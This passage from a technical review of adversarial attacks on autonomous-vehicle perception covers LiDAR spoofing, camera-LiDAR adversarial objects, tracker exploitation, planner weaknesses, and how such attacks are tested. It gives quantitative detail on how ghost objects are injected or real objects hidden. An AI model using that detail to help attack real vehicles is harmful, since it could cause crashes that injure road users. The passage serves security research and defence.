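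In one test, 20 randomly scattered spoofed lidar points about seven metres behind a car were enough to make Frustum-PointNet report the car at the false position. The real car was 25 metres away and represented by 238 points. Frustum-PointNet allows only one 3D object for each object in the image, so the false detection replaced the real one. The autonomous vehicle would then overestimate the distance it had to brake by about seven metres.

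The main experiment covered three LiDAR-only detectors (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) and the four fusion models. The researchers simulated more than 75 million combinations of target vehicle, distance and number of false points (at most 200). For targets 15 to 40 metres away, they could create a false object in nearly every case. At 35 metres, they could also hide about half the targets from every detector except EPNet. For nearly all the detectors, the minimum number of points needed to create a false object averaged below 20.

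These results show that a successful combination usually exists, but they overstate a real attacker's chances. The researchers counted a target as vulnerable if any tested combination worked, whereas a roadside attacker has to choose one without seeing the detector's output.

The attacker needs to know roughly where the target is but nothing about the perception model. The exact pattern of points matters little, since random clusters worked about as well as the outlines of real cars. This could make the attack harder to prevent with random timing, because random timing only moves points along their beams, which keeps them inside the frustum. However, the points might then be too spread out to look like an object, and the physical tests used a VLP-16, which has predictable timing.

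Existing defences rarely recognised the false objects. At least 92 per cent of the sampled successful attacks still worked after CARLO checked the result, and about 90 per cent worked against sequential view fusion. Shadow-Catcher stopped more of them but also rejected 64 to 97 per cent of the real objects reported by the fusion models. The researchers rebuilt these defences because the code was not available.

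The software could also check the distance against the object's apparent size. A car 1.8 metres wide should span 56 pixels at 32 metres, not 72. But a truck 2.3 metres wide would span 72, so the software would also need to identify the type of vehicle. Radar or a second camera could provide an independent distance measurement.

The physical demonstration was more limited than the simulations. The attacker could move a cluster of false points within a car's frustum, but both the spoofing equipment and the victim were stationary. Sato and colleagues have since kept a laser on a car travelling at 60 km/h, but they tested removal attacks and a ghost wall, which need less coordination with a moving target.

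The eighth system in the study was Apollo, which combines separate camera and LiDAR detections. The researchers recorded sensor data in a driving simulator, added the false points afterwards and replayed Apollo's commands. The vehicle made an emergency stop for a ghost object in front of the car it was following. Because the sensor data did not change in response to the vehicle's behaviour, this was not a full closed-loop test.

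### Deceiving the camera and the LiDAR together

The frustum attack works because a correct image is ambiguous about distance. Another approach is to make both sensors' detectors fail. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with physical objects, such as a traffic cone whose slightly altered shape affected both the camera image and the LiDAR points. The sensors measured the cone correctly, so this is not strictly a sensor-level attack, but it tests the same assumption that at least one sensor will provide a correct detection.

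The researchers calculated the shapes with full knowledge of the perception models. They tested four combinations of camera and LiDAR detectors from Apollo and Autoware in 100 KITTI scenes, with the object seven metres ahead. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. The success rate was 100 per cent for cones and benches and at least 91 per cent for toy cars. Changing a cone's shape at random by a similar amount succeeded only eight per cent of the time.

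In real-world tests of the LiDAR half of the attack, a detector reported a specially shaped cube in one of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 scans of an ordinary box. A test of the complete attack used a small-scale road and a cone about one-seventh of full size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, whereas at least one of them found an ordinary cone at 19. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and always stopped for an ordinary one.

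All these systems used rule-based fusion, and the study did not test learned fusion. The attack required much more knowledge of the perception models than the frustum attack did, although shapes calculated for one detector combination worked on others about 75 per cent of the time. The study's strongest results come from models that are now several years old.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* proposes a more direct way to deceive both sensors, by projecting an infrared pattern for the camera and injecting matching LiDAR points. The two signals would have to coincide in space and arrive within the same fusion cycle while the vehicle moves. The paper simulated only the data such an attack would produce, by pasting objects into 400 KITTI images and adding matching point clusters 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported 88 per cent of the false cars and 83 per cent of the false pedestrians.

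The paper is weak evidence about fusion. It describes the target as an early-fusion system, but the detector is PointPillars, which normally uses only LiDAR data, so the false points may have been enough on their own. The study also assumes that an attacker could physically produce both signals.

### Several LiDARs looking at the same place

An attacker may also face more than one LiDAR. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, simulated vehicles with one, two or three sensors that had nearly the same view. Autoware merges their point clouds before detection, so another sensor may still supply the points that one loses.

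Both attacks targeted only the central sensor in 3,115 simulated scenes. One moved up to 400 of an object's points to random distances behind their true positions, and the other removed every point within a wedge of up to 40 degrees. The table shows how much adding LiDARs reduced each attack's success rate for hiding vehicles at full strength.

| Attack on the central LiDAR | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
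|---|---|---|
| Moving up to 400 points | About 75% lower | About 83% lower |
| Removing a 40° wedge | About 65% lower | About 83% lower |

When the attack moved 400 points, a vehicle with one LiDAR detected only about 30 per cent of other vehicles. With two or three LiDARs, it detected more than 99 per cent. It is unclear how this fits with the smaller reductions in the table, since an attack that leaves 99 per cent of vehicles detected almost never succeeds. The pedestrian results are of little use because the detector found fewer than five per cent of pedestrians with one LiDAR even without an attack.

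The protection also depends on where the sensors are. In the two-LiDAR design, they were only seven centimetres apart, so a spreading laser beam might reach both. An attack synchronised with one sensor might not work on the other, but high-frequency removal does not need synchronisation.

Merging point clouds protects less against injection, because a false object in one cloud remains in the merged one. To reject it, the software would have to compare the clouds before merging them and detect that the other LiDARs' beams passed through the space where the object appears to be. This brings back the problem with strict and lenient rules, since software that discards everything detected by only one LiDAR could also discard real objects the others missed.

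### Confirming and dropping an object

A tracker starts a provisional track when it receives a detection it cannot match with an existing object. It confirms the track after enough further detections. If a confirmed object is then missed, the tracker estimates where it should be, and drops the track after enough misses. This prevents a single bad frame from creating or deleting an object, so an attacker must sustain an error over consecutive frames.

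Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as low if the attack works for a single frame, medium if it affects several frames unreliably, and high if it works in every frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames gets at most a medium rating. They consider high continuity necessary for hiding an object, because a tracker can keep following the object through occasional missed detections.

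How much continuity an attacker needs depends on the tracker's rules. Suppose an attack hides a stopped car in 90 per cent of frames, independently from one frame to the next. Over 27 frames, or 2.7 seconds at ten frames per second, the chance that the vehicle never detects the car is

0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06

or about six per cent. But if the tracker requires three detections in a row, the car stays unconfirmed about 98 per cent of the time. The chance of detecting it in any particular three consecutive frames is only 0.1³, or one in 1,000, and 27 frames contain just 25 such sequences. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel more than 37 metres in this time. (The 27 frames and the rule of three are illustrative, and real trackers use different values.)

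An attack's results in successive frames are probably not independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and a detector that recognises the car once will often recognise it again. The attacker may also lose their aim for several frames after a bump, or another vehicle may briefly block the laser. Success also changed with distance in the moving-vehicle tests by Sato and colleagues.

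Suppose the attack still hides the car in 90 per cent of frames, but each period of detection lasts five frames on average.

| Outcome over 27 frames | Independent frames | Detections in groups of about five |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never detects the car | 6% | 50% |
| The tracker never confirms the car | 98% | 67% |

When an attack's successes and failures are grouped into runs of consecutive frames, the vehicle is more likely never to detect the car, but the tracker is also more likely to confirm it. A success rate per frame is therefore not enough to assess an attack, and researchers also need to report how long the successes and failures last.

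If the tracker has confirmed the car before the attack begins, the attacker must instead make it drop the track. Suppose the tracker does this after five misses in a row. If the attack succeeds in each frame independently with a probability of 90 per cent, this takes seven frames on average. The confirmation rule then helps the attacker, because isolated detections are not enough to restore the track.

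The confirmation rule makes it harder for an attacker to get a ghost tracked. If the detector reports the ghost in half of all frames, it takes 14 frames on average to produce three detections in a row. If the detector reports it in ten per cent of frames, it takes about 1,110 frames, or almost two minutes. Once the tracker has confirmed the ghost, however, it fills short gaps and can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous track.

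Stricter confirmation would stop more ghosts but also delay the response to real objects. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about four metres while the tracker waits for three more frames.

### Moving a track without breaking it

A tracker also checks whether a new detection fits the object's expected position, using the same kind of plausibility test as the localisation filter in the previous section. If the difference between the expected and detected positions has a standard deviation of half a metre, a tracker with a 99 per cent threshold accepts a shift of up to about 1.3 metres. It then updates its estimate of the object's speed, so the next shift can continue the same apparent movement.

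Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues used this in two simulated case studies, with 65 false points and a Kalman tracker that received five detections per second. In the first, a car stood 35 metres away at an intersection. The attacker injected ten point clusters over two seconds so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The detector and tracker accepted eight, and the resulting track indicated a collision just over a second later.

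In the second case, the victim vehicle was following a car on a highway at 25 metres per second. Five false clusters in one second made the car ahead seem to speed away, although the distance between the vehicles had not changed. A vehicle with adaptive cruise control might respond by accelerating towards the car ahead.

Both cases assumed precise control over when and where the false clusters appeared, and neither included the victim's response. They still show that a plausibility test alone is not enough, because it can accept a series of small errors that add up to a dangerous one.

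### How a forecast enlarges an error

Prediction can make an attack on a distant object more serious. Suppose a ghost car appears in the middle of the next lane and moves half a metre sideways within half a second. A simple predictor estimates its sideways speed as one metre per second. If Δ is the false movement, *τ* the time over which it occurs and *H* how far ahead the software predicts, the total error is

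Δ + Δ × *H* / *τ*

For a three-second forecast, the predicted shift is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 / 0.5 = 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. The software would predict that the ghost will be in the middle of the victim's lane, even though the attacker had moved it only half a metre.

Zhang and colleagues consider this a more practical way to cause hard braking than creating a ghost directly in front of the vehicle. A false object at medium range can lead to a predicted conflict at close range. But the ghost has to move consistently, which is difficult if the attacker cannot control the distance of its points. Even on the VLP-16, a typical 35-centimetre jump between two scans would look like a speed of 3.5 metres per second and could disrupt the movement the attacker intended.

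Zhang and colleagues also cite an attack on trajectory prediction that was much harder to sustain over six frames than to achieve in one. An attack that causes a wrong forecast in only one frame may therefore not affect driving.

Ordinary software can stop some of these errors. Apollo smooths an object's past movement before predicting its future path. If a smoothing filter averages the last five positions, a one-metre jump in a single frame shifts the average by only 20 centimetres. But if the false shift lasts five frames, the average moves by the full metre.

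Apollo may also skip prediction for objects that are not moving fast enough. An earlier attack placed objects around a parked car to make the victim's software predict that the car would move, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not have made that prediction for a stationary car. Researchers have also attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on lane information.

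A researcher who connects a detector directly to a neural predictor may find an attack that the complete software would stop. However, a stationary ghost remains even if the software skips prediction, and the vehicle may still brake for it as an obstacle.

### Three errors in a chain of modules

Zhang and colleagues tested three other ways errors could spread. Using nuScenes recordings, they connected BEVFusion, which detects objects from camera and LiDAR data, to the tracker AB3DMOT and the predictor Trajectron++. They inserted the errors themselves instead of carrying out a physical attack, and they did not include planning or control. The experiments are examples without success rates, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often.

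In the first experiment, the researchers changed a nearby object's class from car to motorcycle. The tracker treated it as a new object and started a second track. After half a second, it dropped the original car track and lost the car's movement history. The new track was still too short for the predictor, so the vehicle had no forecast for a car it was still detecting. This error requires no false points or false position, but it depends on the tracker handling each class separately. Apollo and Autoware also use an object's class when matching it across frames, though not necessarily in the same way.

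The second experiment delayed the LiDAR data by one second while the camera data arrived on time. BEVFusion then put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle ten metres ahead. Earlier work on misaligned sensors usually assumed delays of less than half a second, but Zhang and colleagues point to attacks on processing time that caused delays of more than eight seconds. BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to late LiDAR data, so other models may be less affected. A system that checked timestamps could reject the old scan, but it would then have no current LiDAR data.

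In the third experiment, the researchers shifted the victim vehicle's estimated position by less than one metre. This displaced the paths of all surrounding vehicles, and in one case the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the victim. A constant shift would not change the other vehicle's measured speed, but could make it appear in a different part of the road. If the position error grew by half a metre over half a second, it would also add a false speed of one metre per second to every surrounding object.

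## When an error changes the driving decision

A ghost car that gets through fusion and tracking may make a vehicle brake hard, slow down slightly or do nothing differently. The effect depends on where the ghost is, how fast the vehicle is going and what it was about to do. Detection scores contain none of this information. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that the usual metrics measure how accurate perception is, not how it affects decisions.

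### The same scene with and without the attack

A tester can check whether an attack changes a decision by running the planner twice on the same scene, once with correct sensor data and once with false data. The tester then compares whether the vehicle stops or goes, which path it takes, how fast it drives and how hard it has to brake. The attack has changed the decision if any of these differs by more than it would between two runs without an attack.

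The tester has to compare the paths on the actual road, because a false vehicle position can shift the whole path sideways without changing it in the planner's coordinates.

A changed decision is not always dangerous. Slowing from 50 to 45 km/h for an object that isn't there is usually harmless. The motion becomes unsafe when, for example, the vehicle gets too close to a real object to stop in time, or brakes so hard that the car behind may hit it. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on what other road users do.

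*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) expresses each driving rule as a function *r*(*τ*) of the driven path *τ*. The function is negative when the vehicle breaks the rule. For a rule that requires a gap of at least one metre, *r* could be the smallest gap minus one, so a gap of 0.6 metres gives −0.4. The paper shows that perception output can score highly on the usual metrics and still make the planner break a rule. *EMPERROR* (2024) searches for plausible detector errors, such as missed or misplaced objects, that push the planned path towards a safety violation. Both papers alter the detector's output, so they show which errors affect a planner but not whether an attacker could cause those errors through a sensor.

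Some errors don't change the driving decision. In an example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), a vehicle has a one-in-three chance of avoiding a traffic cone if it keeps going, and braking hard is the better choice by 5/3 points on the paper's scale. A perception error that makes a collision look almost certain raises that advantage to 5 points, but the vehicle brakes hard with or without the error.

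### How hard a ghost makes the vehicle brake

To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, a vehicle needs a constant deceleration of

*a* = *v*² / (2*d*)

A vehicle travelling at 43 km/h (11.9 m/s) would have to brake at about 14 m/s² to stop before reaching a ghost obstacle five metres ahead. Tyres on dry asphalt can deliver roughly 9 m/s², so the vehicle cannot stop in time. If the ghost is 20 metres ahead, the vehicle needs only 3.6 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking.

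| Distance to the ghost | At 20 km/h | At 43 km/h | At 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.1 m/s² | 14.3 m/s² | 37.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.5 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² | 18.9 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0.8 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 9.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0.4 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² |

The formula assumes that the brakes work immediately. If detection, planning and the brakes take half a second in total, a vehicle at 43 km/h covers six metres before it starts to slow. It would drive through a stationary ghost five metres ahead. To keep the vehicle braking, the attacker would have to keep moving the ghost ahead of it.

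### Two decisions in Apollo

A 2019 study by Cao and colleagues tested how Apollo 3.0 reacts to a close ghost, using consecutive LiDAR scans with false points that had already fooled the detector. In one case, the ghost appeared while the vehicle was travelling at 43 km/h. Apollo decided to stop, and the speed fell to zero within one second.

In the other case, the vehicle was waiting at a red light with a ghost in front of it, and it stayed there when the light turned green. Because the target isn't moving, an attacker could keep this up for a long time and block the junction.

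Going from 43 km/h to zero in one second means decelerating at 11.9 m/s², or about 1.2 g, which is more than the tyres could deliver. This was possible in Apollo's replay tool, Sim-control, because it doesn't model vehicle physics and moves the car exactly as planned. A real car braking at 9 m/s² would need about 1.3 seconds and eight metres to stop. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot directly show the physical consequences, but the test is good evidence that Apollo decided to stop.

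Apollo can also go around obstacles, but its planner requires a minimum distance. This distance is 15 metres by default for a stationary obstacle and depends on relative speed for a moving vehicle. A ghost five metres ahead is too close for either manoeuvre, so Apollo can only stop.

At 20 metres, the same ghost might have caused a lane change instead. If the ghost stayed in place, a vehicle at 43 km/h would reach the 15-metre limit after about 0.4 seconds, so detecting it slightly later could cause a stop rather than a lane change.

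### From a decision to a collision

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used roadside mirrors to create a ghost obstacle in the path of a real Kia Soul running Autoware. The car drove itself at 8 km/h, the speed limit in the car park where they ran the tests, and stopped in every successful attack.

The stops differed because the ghost appeared at different times. When it appeared late, only a few metres away, the car had nearly finished its turn and stopped very abruptly. When it appeared earlier, the car stopped partway through the turn or well before it. In the earliest case, Autoware labelled the ghost "unknown" but still stopped for it.

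At 8 km/h, a car can stop within two metres by braking at only 1.2 m/s². The ghost obstacle's late appearance therefore didn't necessarily require harsh braking, and the abruptness may have come from how Autoware handles close obstacles. The tests show that the driving decision changed and the car physically stopped, but the danger to other traffic is an inference.

Yahia and colleagues examined that danger in the driving simulator CARLA. The attacked vehicle braked from just over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Real tyres can produce that deceleration, which was about 7 m/s². The same thing happened with ghosts of about 200, 55 and 25 points.

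The collision also depended on the driver behind. At 25 km/h, a following vehicle that brakes equally hard but one second later needs a gap of at least seven metres to avoid a crash. With a longer gap, the same attack would have caused only a sudden stop. The simulated vehicle used CARLA's own driving software instead of Autoware, so we cannot infer from this result how the Kia would behave at that speed.

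### How long a real object has to stay hidden

For a hidden object, what matters is whether the vehicle detects it while there is still room to stop. With a delay *t* before the brakes respond, the stopping distance is

*s* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 23 metres to stop, travelling 6.9 metres before it starts to brake and 16.1 metres while braking.

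Suppose the vehicle would normally detect a stopped car 60 metres ahead. The attacker has to hide the car until the vehicle is less than 23 metres away, which means hiding it for about 2.7 seconds, or 27 LiDAR scans. The next table shows what happens if the car then reappears.

| Distance when the car reappears | Time hidden | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 2.7 s | 0 km/h |
| 20 m | 2.9 s | 22 km/h |
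| 15 m | 3.2 s | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 3.6 s | 45 km/h |

Hiding the car for another 0.2 seconds, about two scans, turns a safe stop into a collision at 22 km/h. An attack that ends slightly earlier may only cause harder braking.

The attack also has to begin early enough. In the Apollo simulation by Sato and colleagues, removal that began ten metres before the stationary car almost never caused a collision at 40 km/h. With the delay and braking assumed here, the vehicle needs about 16 metres to stop, so it had probably already slowed considerably by the time removal began.

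Tests on single scans, such as those in Cao and colleagues' 2022 removal study, are hard to interpret. To know whether the attack would cause a collision, a tester also needs the vehicle's speed and the earlier scans. At 50 km/h, for example, a vehicle that detected an object until it was ten metres away should already have been braking for it.

### Why distance and scene decide the outcome

Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that a false or missing object causes hard braking or a collision only if it is close to a moving vehicle. They criticise earlier studies for not always checking this distance.

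Close objects are also harder to fake or hide, because the attacker has more LiDAR points and more of the camera image to forge or suppress. One study in the review made objects as close as five metres disappear, but the attack worked less well at shorter distances. The Apollo vehicle at the traffic light is an exception to the rule about moving vehicles, because the attacker only had to keep it from setting off.

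Some errors affect planning directly. A falsely detected obstacle in the vehicle's path requires the vehicle to stop, and a false estimate of the vehicle's position can lead it to steer off the road. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these from misread signs, delayed detections and wrong predictions, which cause braking or a collision only in carefully designed scenes.

A missed stop sign makes no difference if the vehicle is already stopping behind a queue, and it may not matter if the software also has the sign on its map. If the junction is empty, the vehicle breaks a traffic rule but hits nobody. Researchers usually demonstrate attacks on sign recognition with stop signs because the danger is obvious, and they know less about the effect of misreading other signs.

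The effect of a delay depends on relative speed. If the data are half a second old, the position error is

relative speed × 0.5 seconds

The error in the gap is zero for a car ahead travelling at the victim's speed. It is 6.9 metres for a stationary car if the victim is travelling at 50 km/h. A car crossing the junction at 50 km/h appears 6.9 metres behind its true position, so the planner may treat it as if it had not yet entered the victim's lane.

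Whether a wrong prediction changes the driving decision also depends on the vehicle's surroundings. If the software wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the vehicle may brake, but the same error about a car three lanes away would probably change nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that the success rates of such attacks vary widely with the scene.

An average success rate over random scenes can therefore be misleading. An attack that works in one scene in 50 is a serious problem if the attacker can wait at the right junction, but a much smaller one if the scene depends on what several other drivers do. Zhang and colleagues recommend assessing how easily an attacker can find or create a vulnerable scene. They also suggest that vehicles could recognise risky scenes as they drive and devote more of their defences to those scenes.

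### Stopping for objects beside the road

An attacker may not need an object in the vehicle's path. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for real but harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, that make a planner stop or give up a manoeuvre. It assumes that the vehicle detects them correctly.

To decide when a planner is too cautious, they wrote rules called planning invariants. Each combines a type of scene, a condition on the surrounding objects and the behaviour that should follow. One rule for staying in a lane is, in simplified form:

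all objects are outside the lane and not moving towards it → the vehicle does not stop

The program PlanFuzz generates many arrangements of objects that meet the condition. It measures how close the planner's code came to a stop decision, then varies the arrangements that came closest. It found nine weaknesses in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, none of which a conventional testing tool found in 24 hours.

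| Scene | Object that should not matter | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in a lane (Apollo, Autoware) | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Staying in a lane (Autoware) | Vehicle moving in another lane | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes (Apollo) | Vehicle following close behind | No lane change |
| Going around a blockage (Apollo), two weaknesses | Object off the road, or in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
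| Traffic light (Apollo), two weaknesses | Pedestrian standing near the crossing or leaving it | Permanent or emergency stop |
| Stop sign (Apollo) | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |

The first row covers one weakness in each system, and both come from a safety buffer around stationary objects. Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 metres clear of every such object. With an object just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the usable width was

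2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

Apollo's default vehicle is 2.11 metres wide including its mirrors, so the planner treated the empty lane as blocked. Autoware used a buffer of 1.2 metres, so the problem could also occur on wider roads.

Wan and colleagues confirmed three of the weaknesses in simulations with the complete driving software. In one, Autoware stopped about ten metres before two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. They also drove a car manually past a cardboard box and a bin, then ran Autoware on the recorded LiDAR data. The planner decided to stop in every frame.

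The software dates from 2022 or earlier, though the Apollo 5.0 weaknesses were also present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Evidence about commercial vehicles is weak. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. They suspect the planner because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo had not published the cause.

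Zhang and colleagues list ghost objects beside the road as an unexplored way to exploit these weaknesses. Such a ghost would not have to appear directly in front of the vehicle, and timing errors might matter less. If a ghost is 15 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the side, the typical 35-centimetre jump on a VLP-16 moves it only 3.5 centimetres sideways, which is too little to move it out of a 40-centimetre buffer. Apollo's map-based filter might remove some of the false points, but it did not remove the parked bicycles in the simulation.

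### The cost of ignoring a real obstacle

Only one of the nine weaknesses looks like a programming error. Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to overly cautious rules, which are harder to fix because the caution also protects people. To use the 2.7-metre lane, Apollo would have to reduce its buffer to less than 30 centimetres on each side, leaving less room for error near real objects. Wan and colleagues suggest a buffer that depends on speed, since a slow vehicle needs less space, but have not worked out how to set it safely.

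A simple calculation shows why planners tend to be cautious. Let *p* be the probability that a detected object is real, *C*(hit) the cost of hitting it and *C*(stop) the cost of stopping for nothing. Braking is the better choice if

*p* × *C*(hit) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(stop)

If hitting a real object is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake whenever *p*, the probability that the object is real, is above about one per cent, even though the object may very probably be a ghost. Heavy traffic close behind makes a needless stop more dangerous, so *p* must be higher to justify braking.

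The planner could wait for more evidence, but the vehicle uses up stopping distance while it waits. In the earlier example, a vehicle at 50 km/h had just enough room to stop for a car 23 metres ahead. If it waits another half second to confirm that the car is real, it hits the car at 33 km/h.

Braking gently while waiting is a possible compromise. Braking at 2 m/s² for that half-second slows the vehicle by less than 4 km/h if the object is a ghost, and the impact speed with a real car falls to 26 km/h. If the car is at least 28 metres away, the vehicle can brake gently while it waits and still stop in time. The method works worst for close objects, where a ghost causes the hardest braking.

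Other safeguards check the planner's output while the vehicle is driving. According to Zhang and colleagues, they work best against large or lasting deviations and less well against subtle ones. Ghosts are also hard to detect this way, because the planner is supposed to stop for an obstacle in the vehicle's path. Yahia and colleagues make the same point about Autoware, which behaved as designed throughout their tests. A monitor that relies on the same object list as the planner would approve the stop, so it needs separate evidence, such as a radar measurement showing that the road is clear. But if the radar is wrong, the vehicle may drive into a real obstacle that the LiDAR had detected.

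## Testing attacks on complete driving systems

How dangerous an attack looks depends a good deal on how researchers tested it. A test of an object detector alone shows only whether the attack produces a wrong object list. An open-loop test can include all the driving software, but it replays recorded data regardless of what the software decides. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change its later sensor readings, so the test can end in a collision, a needless stop or an uneventful drive.

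| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False points added to recorded data | How often a detector makes the intended error, over many scenes | The physical attack, and usually everything after detection |
| Open-loop replay | What the software decides for a fixed series of measurements | How the vehicle's reaction changes the next measurements |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the vehicle brakes, collides or leaves its lane, over many runs | Real sensors, and anything the simulator models badly |
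| Hardware in the loop | Whether real equipment connected to a simulation behaves as expected, including its delays | Real roads, tyres and traffic |
| Real vehicle on a closed track | Whether a physical attack changes physical driving | Most scenes, traffic and high speeds |
| Commercial vehicle | Whether an attack works on a product that people drive | The reason for the result, because the software is secret |

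### Recorded drives

*ATLAS* adds false points to 195 recorded Waymo drives of about 20 seconds each, switching the attack on and off every 32 scans. In one version, the ghost car stays in one place on the road and is 15 to 20 metres away when the attack ends. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers about 44 metres during those 32 scans, so the ghost first appears roughly 60 metres ahead. The recorded vehicle never slows for it, but a vehicle under live attack might, which would change every later scan. This hardly matters for comparing detectors, which is the purpose of *ATLAS*, but the results cannot show how a vehicle would react.

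Open-loop replay also tests the later stages of the software, as in the 2019 test in which Apollo decided to stop for a ghost obstacle. It is most reliable for the first decision after the attack begins, because the recording does not change in response to the software's decisions. If the software brakes at 4 m/s², the vehicle should be 18 metres behind its recorded position after three seconds, but the software still receives scans taken from the recorded position.

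### Simulations that let the vehicle react

*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers and found that closed-loop tests were rare. Only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences it counted had a system-level test. Every attack in a comparable survey of drone security had one.

PASS is a platform that makes it easier to test attacks on complete driving systems. It connects driving software, such as Apollo or Autoware, to a simulated vehicle and road. A program called the bridge passes sensor data to the software and returns its driving commands to the simulated vehicle. To simulate a sensor-level attack, a tester alters the data in the bridge, for example by deleting LiDAR points. The vehicle then moves as the software commands, and the simulator computes the next scan from the new position.

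To check the simulator, the researchers compared its stop-sign detections with those from 20 real drives. The average correlation was 0.75, where 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion. They consider this good enough, but correlation does not show that the detection rates were equal. A simulator in which the detector missed the sign twice as often at every distance would still have a correlation of 1. The check also covered only one altered sign, so it provides little evidence about how well a simulator reproduces a laser attack.

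Hallyburton and colleagues tested their attacker inside the sensor in Apollo simulations and on recorded data. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the fusion software relied heavily on the LiDAR for distance. LiDAR attacks led to emergency braking or collisions. The researchers then changed the fusion software to track LiDAR and camera detections separately before combining the tracks. This reduced the rate of safety-critical incidents to under five per cent for all the attacks tested. An attacker with a laser has less control over the data than one inside the sensor, so the attack results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of roadside spoofing.

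A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces part of the simulation with real equipment, such as the car's computer. This can reveal delays that do not appear on a fast desktop computer. For example, it could show whether the network Yoshida and colleagues use to repair jammed scans can run fast enough on a car's computer. But if the tester feeds in the false data electronically, the test leaves out aiming, weather and the sensor's own defences.

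### Real vehicles on closed tracks

A research vehicle cost about $250,000 according to the 2022 survey, and attacks meant to cause crashes are dangerous to test. Experiments with real vehicles are therefore few, slow and short.

The studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a physical attack can change how a vehicle drives. Yahia and colleagues used mirrors to attack a Kia travelling at 8 km/h, and it stopped in every successful attack. Sato and colleagues attacked a small self-driving vehicle at low speed in their moving-vehicle study. According to *ATLAS*, that study showed that about 1,000 false points arranged as a wall are enough to trigger emergency braking. Hallyburton and Pajic made a car stop with malware in its LiDAR, but demonstrated each effect on the complete vehicle only once.

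None of these experiments can provide a reliable success rate for city traffic. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² stops in less than a metre from 8 km/h but needs 24 metres from 50 km/h. At the higher speed, the attacker has to spoof the sensor from much farther away, and the tracker has more time to detect an inconsistency.

### Stop signs that fool the detector but not the vehicle

The most direct comparisons of component-level and system-level success use altered stop signs. A printed pattern on the sign prevents the detector from recognising it, but the camera still records the sign correctly, so this is not a sensor-level attack. The method still applies to sensor-level attacks because the tracker and planner receive only the detector's output, and a missed detection has the same effect on them whether a sticker or a laser caused it. The timing of the misses differs between attacks, so a tester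 has to measure it separately for each one.

The PASS study tested three kinds of altered stop sign on a simulated vehicle at five speeds from 16 to 48 km/h, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. One kind fooled the detector in more than 90 per cent of frames within ten metres, but it made the vehicle cross the stop line only at 16 km/h. The other two fooled the detector in 50 consecutive frames at 16 km/h but did not make the vehicle cross the line at any speed. Where the vehicle did stop, it was because the tracker had confirmed the sign before the detector lost it and kept it in memory for long enough.

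In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size altered signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to four. They measured how often four camera detectors found the sign in this footage in each of nine distance ranges. In the simulator, they deleted correct detections to match the measured rates, while a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers drove the vehicle.

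The five combinations of attack and detector had component-level success rates between 5 and 71 per cent, but the vehicle never ran the stop sign in ten runs each at 40, 48 and 56 km/h.

The attack accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71 per cent. That figure is an average over the nine distance ranges, and this detector, YOLO v2, never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The study's detection rates imply that an unaltered sign would score 66 per cent on the same measure.

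The attacks also worked at the wrong distances to prevent the vehicle from stopping in time. At 48 km/h, it needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from one of the altered signs, another detector, YOLO v3, still detected the sign in 90 per cent of frames, so the tracker continued to track it.

The simulation may underestimate the attacks somewhat, because it deleted detections at random. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six misses in a row. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and independent misses, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is one in a million. Real misses tend to come in groups, which makes a run of six much more likely.

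### When component-level success does carry through

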